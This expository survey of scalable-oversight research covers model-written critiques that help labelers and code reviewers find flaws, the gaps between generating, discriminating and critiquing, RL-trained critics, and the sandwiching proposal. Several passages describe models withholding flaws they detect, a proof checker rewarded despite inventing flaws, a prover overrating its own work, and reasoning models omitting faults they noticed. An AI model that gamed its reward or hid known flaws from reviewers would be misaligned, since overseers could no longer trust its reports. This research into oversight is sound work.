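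The readers' own quotations helped surprisingly little because, although relevant, they were often too short to settle a claim without their context. Half of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning about the story. One annotator wrote that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". *PRELUDE* (2025) tests models on this difficulty by asking them whether an invented backstory for a character is consistent with the novel. The best system at the time scored more than 15% below people, on questions chosen to be hard to split into subquestions.

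One later checker, *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), handles scattered evidence by using the tree of summaries. It starts with a claim in the final summary, looks for support in the summaries directly below, and follows that support down to the original text. It can combine sentences from several places. If a claim has support at one level but loses it further down, the program reports where the error probably entered. For the marriage proposal, this check would lead back to the passage about the heroine's hand, but a model that reads only that passage could make the same mistake again.

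*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), which concerns answers based on retrieved documents, adds a step for this problem. A model first checks each claim against separate pieces of the source. A second check then decides again from the full source, using the earlier results only as hints about where to look, because a claim that no single piece supports may still follow from several together.

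## Whether model-written critiques help people find flaws

The book labelers had short inputs to check, but no help noticing flaws they had missed. In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model could help by writing critiques, each describing a specific flaw in an answer. They hoped that confirming a flaw would be easier than finding one.

The task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as its setting. In one story, a quiet king who does every job himself instead of giving orders turns out to be Steve from the video game *Minecraft*. A summary of the setting placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

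OpenAI's labelers wrote over 6,000 such questions and summaries about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They also wrote about 15,000 critiques, mostly of model-written summaries, and marked about 42,000 model-written critiques as helpful or unhelpful. The researchers used behavioral cloning on all of this data to train one model that could write summaries, criticize them and estimate how likely a labeler was to find each critique helpful.

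### The experiment

Each question in the experiment had three answers. The best model wrote one, and a labeler wrote an honest one and then a deliberately misleading one with a flaw that was hard to detect. Six other labelers who had not seen the passage worked on each question. Each answer went to two of them, one with help and one without. A difference on a single question could reflect a more careful labeler, so only averages over many questions are informative.

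The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. With no time limit, labelers had to write as many different critiques of the answer as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed, and rate the answer from 1 to 7.

Assisted labelers also saw up to eight critiques by the best model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, with the estimates shown. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

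Labelers found about 50% more critiques with help from model-written critiques. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's answers, compared with 54% without help, and gave those answers an average rating of 4.9 instead of 5.6. The time per task barely changed. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work, and after the researchers adjusted for the number of critiques, help made no difference to the time. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 critiques per answer without help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight, and all three groups took about six minutes.

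Most of the added critiques concerned minor flaws or omissions. Labelers also found more major and critical flaws and more inaccuracies, but these increases were smaller.

Labelers relied heavily on the model's list of critiques. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they took from it, and they took about as many as unassisted labelers found in total. If assisted labelers had 1.5 critiques for every one found without help, and about one of those came from the model, they wrote only about half as many of their own as unassisted labelers did. This may be harmless, since the list could already contain what they would have written, but it could also mean that they searched less.

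### Planted flaws

A weakness of these results is that a labeler who sees eight criticisms of a good answer may accept some that are wrong, which would lengthen her list and lower her rating just as finding real flaws would. Saunders and colleagues used the misleading answers to tell these cases apart.

Labelers writing a misleading answer were told to include a severe flaw that would take readers a long time to find. For example, the answer could contradict something the passage only implied, or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The labeler who planted the flaw also wrote a critique exposing it, and later checked whether the others had found the flaw and whether each of their critiques was valid.

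| Misleading answers | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

The ranges are one standard error either way. The share of planted flaws that labelers found was 18 percentage points higher with help. That difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Its size is much less certain, and anything from about 4 to 32 points would fit the data. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the two percentages, which imply that labelers with help found about two thirds more of the planted flaws, although its summary of contributions puts the increase at 50%. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

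The share of critiques that were valid was nearly the same with and without the model's help, which is good evidence that the help did not make labelers much less discerning. But labelers with help wrote more critiques in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer. A developer who treats every critique as a real flaw would therefore collect more false reports as well as more correct ones.

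This check covered only the misleading answers. Nobody had a list of the real flaws in the model's answers, so some of the fall in those answers' ratings may reflect unfair or trivial criticism. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that some critiques found with help were nit-picky. They also reported that labelers agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, which was no better than when comparing answers. This counts against the assumption that help is easier to judge than the original task, though people can also disagree about which of two valid critiques matters more.

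### The comparison task that came first

Saunders and colleagues had originally tried to help labelers with a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Developers usually train reward models on this kind of judgment. Because the task had no objectively correct answers, the researchers treated the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers as ground truth and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it.

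Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. Labelers made comparisons faster with help, but measuring any gain in accuracy would have required much more labeling, so the researchers dropped the comparison task and asked labelers to find flaws instead.

The scoring was somewhat biased against the critiques, because a labeler could be marked wrong for acting on a critique that revealed a flaw all five unassisted labelers had missed. Even so, the failure limits what we can conclude about training from the main experiment. A longer list of flaws improves a comparison only if it leads the labeler to choose a better answer. If a critic finds one more minor omission in each of two summaries, the labeler has more critiques to report, but her choice stays the same, and so does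 the training data for the reward model.

Saunders and colleagues argued that their experiment did support a different training signal, in which labelers mark whether an answer has any flaws. They did not train a model on assisted comparisons or assisted flaw judgments. Human-written critiques did help, and labelers rated them as helpful much more often than the model's, which suggests that the comparison task might have worked with a better critic.

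The critic was also trained only to imitate critiques by the same pool of labelers that it later helped, so it was unlikely to point out a flaw that none of them could have found. Saunders and colleagues described the effect as helping labelers to be more careful. That is useful, but the labelers already understood the task and needed only about ten minutes for it. The models could also detect some flaws that they did not describe, and their critiques could not help labelers find those.

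### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) addressed two of these limits in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used computer code, where a bug is often a matter of fact, and they trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, with RLHF.

Most of the training data came from planted bugs. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and wrote an explanation of it. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention. When the researchers left the planted bugs out of the training data, the critic was much worse.

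CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The model-written critiques contained far more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the human ones. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance with a search procedure that favored critiques that made more or fewer points, but they did not know which setting would be best for training.

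Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They often removed its comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's but more than those of unassisted contractors. They mainly filtered what the model found, whereas in the 2022 experiment the model had helped people search for flaws.

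The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. There was also no independent record of which answers were bad, a problem that planted flaws were meant to avoid.

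McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would train one model on assisted judgments and another on unassisted ones, then compare the code they write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They acknowledged that this assumption could be wrong, because a critic can introduce its own biases, and consistent biases do more harm in training than random mistakes.

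By late 2025 OpenAI had a stronger code reviewer in daily use, which could search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explained that they had accepted somewhat fewer real finds in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted each comment to have a high expected value, which can be written as

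$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it, and $F$ is the further cost of a false alarm. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a correct comment saves an hour, it is worth showing when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If it saves only 6 minutes, the chance must be about 94%.

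At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that they took the comments seriously, but it doesn't measure how many bugs both they and the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues recommended a different, more sensitive automatic checker for training, where false alarms matter less. Critiques were first meant to help the people who supply training judgments, but in this system a model supplies some of those judgments directly.

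### Studies with people since 2024

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who receive AI critiques keep searching for problems themselves. They had 29 developers review short programs with planted problems. For some programs the developers worked alone, and for others they started from a GPT-4 review that contained, on average, 42% of the planted problems. Their final reviews included a median of 50% in both cases.

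The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points, and the extra problems they reported as a result were mostly less serious than the planted ones. They also focused on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned and found few further planted problems. The reviews they wrote alone covered 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for the reviews that started from GPT-4's. If a critique replaces a person's own search, it helps only when it includes more problems than the person would have found, a risk also suggested by the short lists of Saunders and colleagues' assisted labelers. Tufano and colleagues suggested showing people the automatic review only after they have finished their own.

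In a third condition, the developers started from a review that covered every planted problem and that they were told an AI had written. They kept almost all of it, but it saved them no time compared with working alone, because they still had to check each point in the code.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, came closer to the comparison task that Saunders and colleagues had dropped. They gave 32 annotators difficult multiple-choice questions from mathematics and English exams. At one stage, annotators read two AI answers before choosing their own. At the next, they also read two AI critiques of those answers. The models were the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

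| Exam and model | Correct after reading AI answers | Correct after also reading AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 53% | 56% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 69% | 70% |
| English, 7 billion | 59% | 67% |
| English, 72 billion | 67% | 64% |

Wen and colleagues were encouraged that people usually scored higher than the AI outputs they had read, but the critiques added little. The largest gain was about five more correct answers out of 64 (the percentages are all multiples of 1/64), and in one case people did worse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, likewise found no overall advantage from two other simple forms of help.

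Assistance helped reviewers more in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases in which the defendant has not responded. Reviewers checked whether the filings met a list of requirements, such as proof that the defendant had agreed to the debt. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they worked 24% to 34% faster. The method suits such requirements because a reviewer can settle most points by reading the cited page.

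Some evidence for the bias that worried McAleese and colleagues also comes from a study of suggested labels instead of critiques. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw a model's suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. The model appeared much more accurate when the researchers scored it against these labels than against labels from unassisted people. A developer who collects assisted judgments could mistake this agreement for progress.

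Critiques may have a similar effect. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to establish that the critique narrowed the spread of ratings, but the test would be easy to repeat with more papers.

Peer review is a natural place to test model-written critiques, because expert reviewers miss many flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The paper's own randomized trial, at a conference with over 24,000 papers, could not show whether critiques help, because even its more permissive policy barred reviewers from asking a model for a paper's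 weaknesses.

Several other studies have asked experts to judge AI critiques. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, and some said the AI raised major points that every human reviewer had missed. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers found AI critiques of their own study designs useful. Experts are more likely than hired labelers to recognize a bad critique, but because neither study planted known flaws in the work being reviewed, the results do not fully separate correct critiques from convincing ones.

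In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 flaws in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. Saunders and colleagues' critic had helped most with omissions, but it could compare the summary with the full passage, while a paper with a missing detail may contain no trace of it. Litvak did not give the critiques to human reviewers or count false alarms, so we don't know how many false errors a reviewer using the best system's list would have to separate from the 71 real ones.

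## What models can detect in their own answers but do not say

Besides studying how their models helped people, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a model could describe a real flaw in its own answer, and whether it could recognize bad answers more reliably than it could explain what was wrong with them.

### One model for every task

Each model learned six main tasks together, along with a few minor ones:

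| Task | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | A passage and a question | A summary |
| Discrimination | The same, plus an answer | Whether the answer has any flaws |
| Critique | The same, plus an answer | A description of one flaw |
| Judging a critique | The same, plus an answer and a critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful |
| Refinement with a critique | The same, plus an answer and a critique | A new answer that deals with the critique |
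| Direct refinement | The same, plus an answer | A better answer |

If one model wrote the answers and another the critiques, the critic might miss a flaw because it had learned less about the subject. Training one network on both tasks removes this difference, so Saunders and colleagues expected the critic to "know" about any mistake the answering model "knows about". *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, a 2026 study, offers some support for this. It found that models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. But a network can use information in one task and fail to use it in another, and Saunders and colleagues wanted to detect such failures.

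For the yes-or-no tasks, they used the model's probabilities instead of its single-word reply. The discrimination score is

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

where "Yes" means that the answer has a flaw. A lower score therefore indicates a better answer, and the researchers could rank several answers by it. They scored critiques for helpfulness in the same way.

The researchers compared five models of different capability, ranking them by loss rather than number of parameters. The models were trained on different text, among other differences, so one with more parameters was not necessarily more capable. Loss measures, in nats per token, how badly a model predicts what labelers wrote in examples held out from training. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gives the labeler's actual next token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1 nat means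 about 37%. Among directly comparable models, those with more parameters generally had lower loss. Below, a "larger" model means one with lower loss.

### Criticizing their own answers

If checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model can recognize mistakes that it failed to avoid. Greater scale could help or hurt self-critique, because a more capable model writes better critiques but also makes fewer and subtler mistakes.

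Labelers found nothing to criticize in less than 15% of the worst models' answers, compared with over 30% of the best models' answers. Larger models' answers were also harder for models to critique, even when labelers had found a flaw in them. Yet labelers found a larger model's critiques of its own answers helpful more often than a smaller model's. This was true both for all answers and for only those with a known flaw. Counting only the flawed answers is fairer, because the model had to critique every answer and could not write a helpful critique of a perfect one.

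Saunders and colleagues did not claim that the trend they found was a general law. Their training data contained more critiques of answers from capable models, although they thought this had little effect. They also did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which might teach the answering model to hide flaws as well as teach the critic to find them.

A model that checks its own answers may also have the same blind spots it had when it wrote them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept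 70% to 90% of its own.

### Using critiques to improve answers

A good critique should also help a model write a better answer. Saunders and colleagues had each model revise its answers, either directly or in response to one of its own critiques, and keep the original if it had the better discrimination score. Both kinds of revision improved the larger models' answers but did little or nothing for the smaller ones. When the small models had to use their revisions regardless of score, the ones based on critiques were exceptionally poor.

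Revising with a critique seemed better than revising directly only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. This takes more computation, which could instead be used to generate several answers or direct revisions. Choosing the best of eight new answers did about as well as revising with the best of eight critiques, and choosing the best of eight direct revisions was possibly better. The results were noisy, but they give no clear reason to prefer critiques when a model can try several times.

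A better critic can change this result. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a critic with reinforcement learning and left the answering model unchanged. With this critic, one round of answering, critique and revision beat a majority vote among twelve answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning to solve the problems directly.

The answering model also has to act on the critique. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, tested several ways of organizing copies of one model on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. All of the systems below could try again after an automatic checker rejected an answer:

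| System | Problems solved | Average tokens per problem | Useful critiques that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 79% | 48,000 | – |
| A solver with a separate reviewer | 85% | 400,000 | 34% |
| Three copies discussing a shared answer | 89% | 616,000 | 94% |

The separate reviewer's warnings were correct more often than those in the group discussion (86% against 64%), but the solver usually kept its answer anyway. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique made the results worse. The table also shows that a single copy solved most of the problems with about an eighth of the tokens the reviewer system needed.

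### Measuring the gaps

The central measurement in the 2022 study compared generating answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and critiquing them. To put these abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues asked how good an answer each would deliver:

- $G$ is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- $D$ is the average quality when the model writes $N$ answers and its discrimination score selects one.
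- $C$ is the average quality when the model writes $N$ answers and a critique of each, a person judges the critiques, and the answer with the least severe valid criticism is selected.

The three gaps are the differences between these numbers:

$$\text{GD gap} = D-G \qquad \text{GC gap} = C-G \qquad \text{CD gap} = D-C$$

The main measurements used two answers to the same question ($N=2$), so a discriminator could not do better by detecting that the question was hard and that any answer to it would probably be wrong.

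Suppose a model adds two long numbers correctly 60% of the time. If it makes two independent attempts, both are right in 36% of cases, both are wrong in 16%, and only one is right in the remaining 48%. Choosing between the answers affects accuracy only in these mixed pairs.

Suppose the discriminator recognizes the wrong answer in two thirds of the mixed pairs and picks at random in the rest. It then picks the right answer in five sixths of the mixed pairs, or 40% of all cases, so $D$ is 36% + 40% = 76%. The critic points out a real error in only half of the mixed pairs, and the choice is random in the other half. The right answer is then chosen in three quarters of the mixed pairs, or 36% of all cases, so $C$ is 36% + 36% = 72%. The GD gap is 16 points, the GC gap is 12 and the CD gap is 4. A perfect discriminator would reach only 84%.

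The CD gap matters most for oversight. If it is positive, the model's yes-or-no judgment catches bad answers that a person relying on its critiques would accept. A negative GC gap would be worse, because answers selected with the help of critiques would then be worse than the model's first attempt.

### Summaries and four tasks with computable answers

Summaries have no computable right answer, so labelers rated their quality from 1 to 7, marked whether each was free of flaws, and compared selected summaries with ordinary ones. $G$ scores 50% on this last measure by definition, and neither $D$ nor $C$ can exceed 75% when selecting from two answers, so any differences must fall within a narrow range.

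Discrimination ($D$) and critique ($C$) were both higher than generation ($G$), and their lead may have grown slightly with scale. The study's central negative result is that $D$ was also higher than $C$, by about the same amount at every scale. Larger models wrote better critiques, but showed no clear trend toward closing this gap.

Saunders and colleagues repeated the measurement on four synthetic tasks, for which a program could check both answers and critiques:

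| Task | What the model must do | What counts as a valid critique | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit, with its correct value | Negative |
| 3-SAT | Choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
| Alphabetizing | Put a list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order | Negative |
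| RACE | Answer two multiple-choice questions about a passage | The question with the wrong answer, and the right choice | Negative |

The main text reports a negative gap only for addition and RACE. An appendix also lists alphabetizing, so that result is less certain. The gap may have fallen with scale on most of the tasks, but it rose on RACE. Larger models generally gave more valid critiques of their own wrong answers, though less consistently than with summaries. The improvement in self-critique therefore partly carried over from summarization to tasks with known answers, but the steady CD gap did not.

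A negative gap seems odd because it means that critiques selected better answers than the model's own judgment did. This probably happens because a program checks the critic's suggestions, while the discriminator has to judge without that help whether there is an error. Suppose the model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050. The critic can suggest that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, and the program confirms it. If the sum had been correct, the program would have rejected any suggestion, so a bad guess would do no harm.

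Even when critiques are easy to check, a model may not be able to write them. In the 3-SAT task, for example, checking a critique means looking at one short clause, yet the critic still did worse than the discriminator.

### What a steady gap could mean

Saunders and colleagues took the summary result as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge they do not express in critiques. Part of this gap may exist because the critic had only one attempt. When a person saw eight critiques of each answer, the selected answers improved, but they still seemed worse than the ones the discriminator chose.

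Another possibility is that the discriminator relies on patterns that are hard to state as flaws, just as people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance without being able to explain how. Saunders and colleagues also suggested that the discriminator might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose answers often have flaws. In that case, it could judge an answer correctly without detecting anything wrong in it, and better training would have no unspoken criticism to bring out.

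Part of the gap could also come from how it was measured. Labelers supplied the ground truth, and the assistance experiment had shown that they miss many flaws. A discriminator trained on their judgments can learn to miss the same flaws and so agree with them. Someone who reads a critique pointing out such a flaw may reject an answer that other labelers rated highly, which lowers $C$.

One test avoided much of this problem by having the model distinguish between honest and deliberately misleading answers that labelers had written to the same questions. The model's discrimination score was more accurate than its helpfulness score for its best critique, no matter how many critiques it wrote. But people did not judge the critiques in this test, and the helpfulness score may have favored trivial complaints over serious ones.

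Later work at OpenAI cast doubt on whether discrimination measures everything a model can detect. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to recognize code with planted bugs. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. If critics often find what a discriminator misses, a small CD gap does not show that a model's critiques include every flaw it can detect. I therefore read the 2022 gap as good evidence that critique and discrimination gave different results, but much weaker evidence of how much the models could detect and left out of their critiques.

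Reasoning models allow a more direct test because they write out their working before they answer. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven such models requests for recommendations that contained a faulty premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the model noted the fault in its reasoning but did not mention it in its answer, even though it was able to put the fault into words.

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of replies to people in crisis, found a related pattern in the requirements that models' replies missed. In 85% of cases, weighted by importance, a model did not prefer the reply that met the missed requirement over one that didn't, though it could identify that reply once given the requirement. It failed to tell the two replies apart in only 4% of cases by the same weighting. A general request for flaws may therefore reveal less than a specific question.

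### Critics trained with reinforcement learning

The critics of 2022 learned only by imitation. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic for its effect. The critic commented on a program, another model revised the program, and the critic earned a reward if the new version passed its tests. Before this, they had trained the critic by imitation on critiques that a model wrote with access to the test results. On difficult programming problems, of which the answering model solved 7.9% without revision, the critics compared as follows:

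| Critic | Score for judging programs (out of 100) | Problems solved after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 61.2 | 8.4% |
| Imitation only | 68.6 | 8.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 11.8% |

Training by imitation made the critic a better judge, but its critiques were no more useful overall, because they led the other model to break almost as many correct programs as it fixed incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning then made the critiques much more useful but barely changed the judging score. This suggests that a gap between how well a critic judges and how well it criticizes can come from its training. *RefCritic* (2025) also found imitation insufficient and got better results by rewarding both correct judgments and successful revisions. In both studies a model read the critiques, so neither shows that a person would have understood the flaws.

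Reinforcement learning can also widen the gap between what a model detects and what it says if it rewards the wrong thing. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs by rewarding scores close to those of experts. They noted that such a checker can earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invents the flaws it reports. They therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and made the checker's reward depend on that judgement too. The second model's average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the checker's scores did not change. These ratings may overstate the improvement because the same model helped determine the reward.

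Their proof-writing model had a similar problem. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate checker easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the checker's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment, all between 0 and 1. (They also required a fixed format.) A writer that calls a worthless proof perfect gets nothing. If it gives the same proof a 0 and explains the errors well, it gets 0.24, and a perfect proof with a sound assessment gets 1. After training, the model typically identified the real problems in proofs that it could not complete.

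### Does the gap persist?

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison close to the CD gap in *AdvancedMathBench*. They gave eleven models 888 proofs that experts had already checked, and scored both the verdicts and the reasons. On average, the models rejected 57% of the flawed proofs, but they rejected only 45% with an explanation that agreed well enough with the experts'. About one in five correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

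Stronger models did not have a clear advantage. The share was 25% for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the best proof writer, and 21% for the much weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share, 8%, but it rejected few flawed proofs overall. Some of this is not unspoken knowledge, because a strict judge will reject some bad proofs by luck. GPT-5.5, for example, also rejected 21% of the valid proofs.

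Kong and colleagues found that rewarding a checker for its reasons as well as its verdicts improved the verdicts. In a separate test, the checker rejected 72% of flawed proofs, compared with 67% when only the verdict was rewarded. Training a model to explain flaws can thus also improve its discrimination, which the original gap measurements treated as a fixed standard for explanations to meet.

The same study compared writing proofs with checking them. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but not much better at checking overall (0.21), partly because some of them rejected too many valid proofs. GPT-5.5 also missed kinds of errors that it rarely made itself. Incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps caused only 2 of its 94 failures as a writer, but 25 of the 112 flawed proofs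 it accepted as a checker had such errors.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports better results for checking. Its eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but their verdicts in critiques agreed with those of a stronger model 88% to 96% of the time. However, a single agreement rate can hide poor detection of errors. In Kong and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-120b accepted 95% of the valid proofs but rejected only 39% of the flawed ones. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the advantage of checking appeared reliably only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training.

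Repeating a check can also catch more errors. Kong and colleagues ran their final checker eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. This raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 81% to 79%. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) similarly required a solution to pass five checks.

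McAleese and colleagues used competition problems so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a program that passed the tests. Contractors then had 20 minutes to choose between a passing and a failing program, with one critique of each but no way to run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers suspected that one critique was not enough to find a bug in a program selected from so many attempts, but they did not test whether more computation for the critic would have made the critiques useful.

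## Testing oversight between novices and experts: the sandwiching proposal

In the OpenAI studies, labelers could do each piece of the work unaided, given enough time. Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors is a different problem, and it is hard to study because the researchers may be unable to tell whether an experiment succeeded. To get around this, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in March 2021 that people who lack some expertise try to get expert-quality work from a model, and that experts check the result. Cotra called the design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

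Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3's training text included a great deal about symptoms and treatments, and she thought the model could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But when someone asked it about an illness, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. A doctor could improve its answers by rewarding good advice and rejecting bad advice. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than the model could do the same, and how they could tell whether they were getting the best advice it could give.

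The problem does not arise for every model that outperforms people. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognize as good. But unlike health advice, Go has rules that determine success, so the program can learn from the results of its games alone, without anyone judging its moves.

### Who may do what

Bowman and colleagues set out the roles in their 2022 paper:

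| Party | In the medical example | Abilities | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | People without medical training | Understand the task and want to do it well, but lack knowledge or skills they need to judge the answers | Question, prompt or train the model as they like, without help from experts |
| Model | GPT-3 | Has most of the necessary knowledge, but does not use it reliably | Does the task, and may help the non-experts judge its work |
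| Experts | Doctors | Can judge the answers | Evaluate the result |

The ban on expert help includes anything experts have already written, so the non-experts cannot look up a treatment in a medical journal. They could remove some bad guesses by asking the model the same question in many ways and accepting only consistent answers with reasonable-sounding evidence. But GPT-3 also learned from outdated and debunked research, and it might repeat a popular mistake however the question is worded.

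Experts take no part in a sandwiching experiment until the end because the non-experts represent everyone who will one day supervise a model that no expert can check. If a doctor corrected the model's medical advice halfway through, the experiment would show only that doctors can supervise such advice. Doctors judge the advice at the end so that researchers can find mistakes that would otherwise be discovered only when a patient followed it.

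Cotra's own examples had a slightly different order. Expert programmers would first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code would then try to match that model's performance. She suggested the same for translation between English and French, with supervisors who know only one of the languages and perhaps have a dictionary. The order makes little difference as long as nothing from the experts reaches the non-experts. Keeping the experts' help from the non-experts makes sandwiching deliberately inefficient. When readers thought her proposal sounded like ordinary product development, Cotra answered in part that a company that wanted a medical chatbot would simply hire doctors.

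In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had already argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that aligning AI with human values raises questions about human reasoning, emotion and bias that only experiments can answer. A passage quoted in *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* adds that this work should not wait for better machine learning, since some problems may appear only in realistic settings, such as conversations about values. By 2021, GPT-3 had made it possible to run such experiments with a model that contained information its supervisors lacked.

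### Capability and misalignment

Researchers need a test of what a model could do before they can say that it "could" give better advice than it does. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention can make it perform well, such as showing it a few worked answers or fine-tuning it (training it further) on a moderate amount of good data. They call it misaligned on the task if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when simply asked to do it.

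Suppose GPT-3 gives sound answers to 50 out of 100 health questions when a user types them in, and to 80 after brief training on doctors' answers. The shortfall of 30 is due to misalignment, and the other 20 failures are due to a lack of capability. If non-experts find a way to get 70 sound answers without the doctors' help, they have recovered two thirds of the shortfall.

The definition gives an odd result when a model fails only because of a bad prompt. For example, a user types a few words about a rash, and the model continues with more posts from an imaginary forum. If the same words follow a line introducing a dermatologist's advice column, the model gives good advice. Because a better prompt is such a small intervention, the model counts as capable and therefore as misaligned. That sounds wrong if "misaligned" suggests that the model has aims of its own, since it continued the text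 plausibly, as it was trained to do, and one could equally blame the user for the failure.

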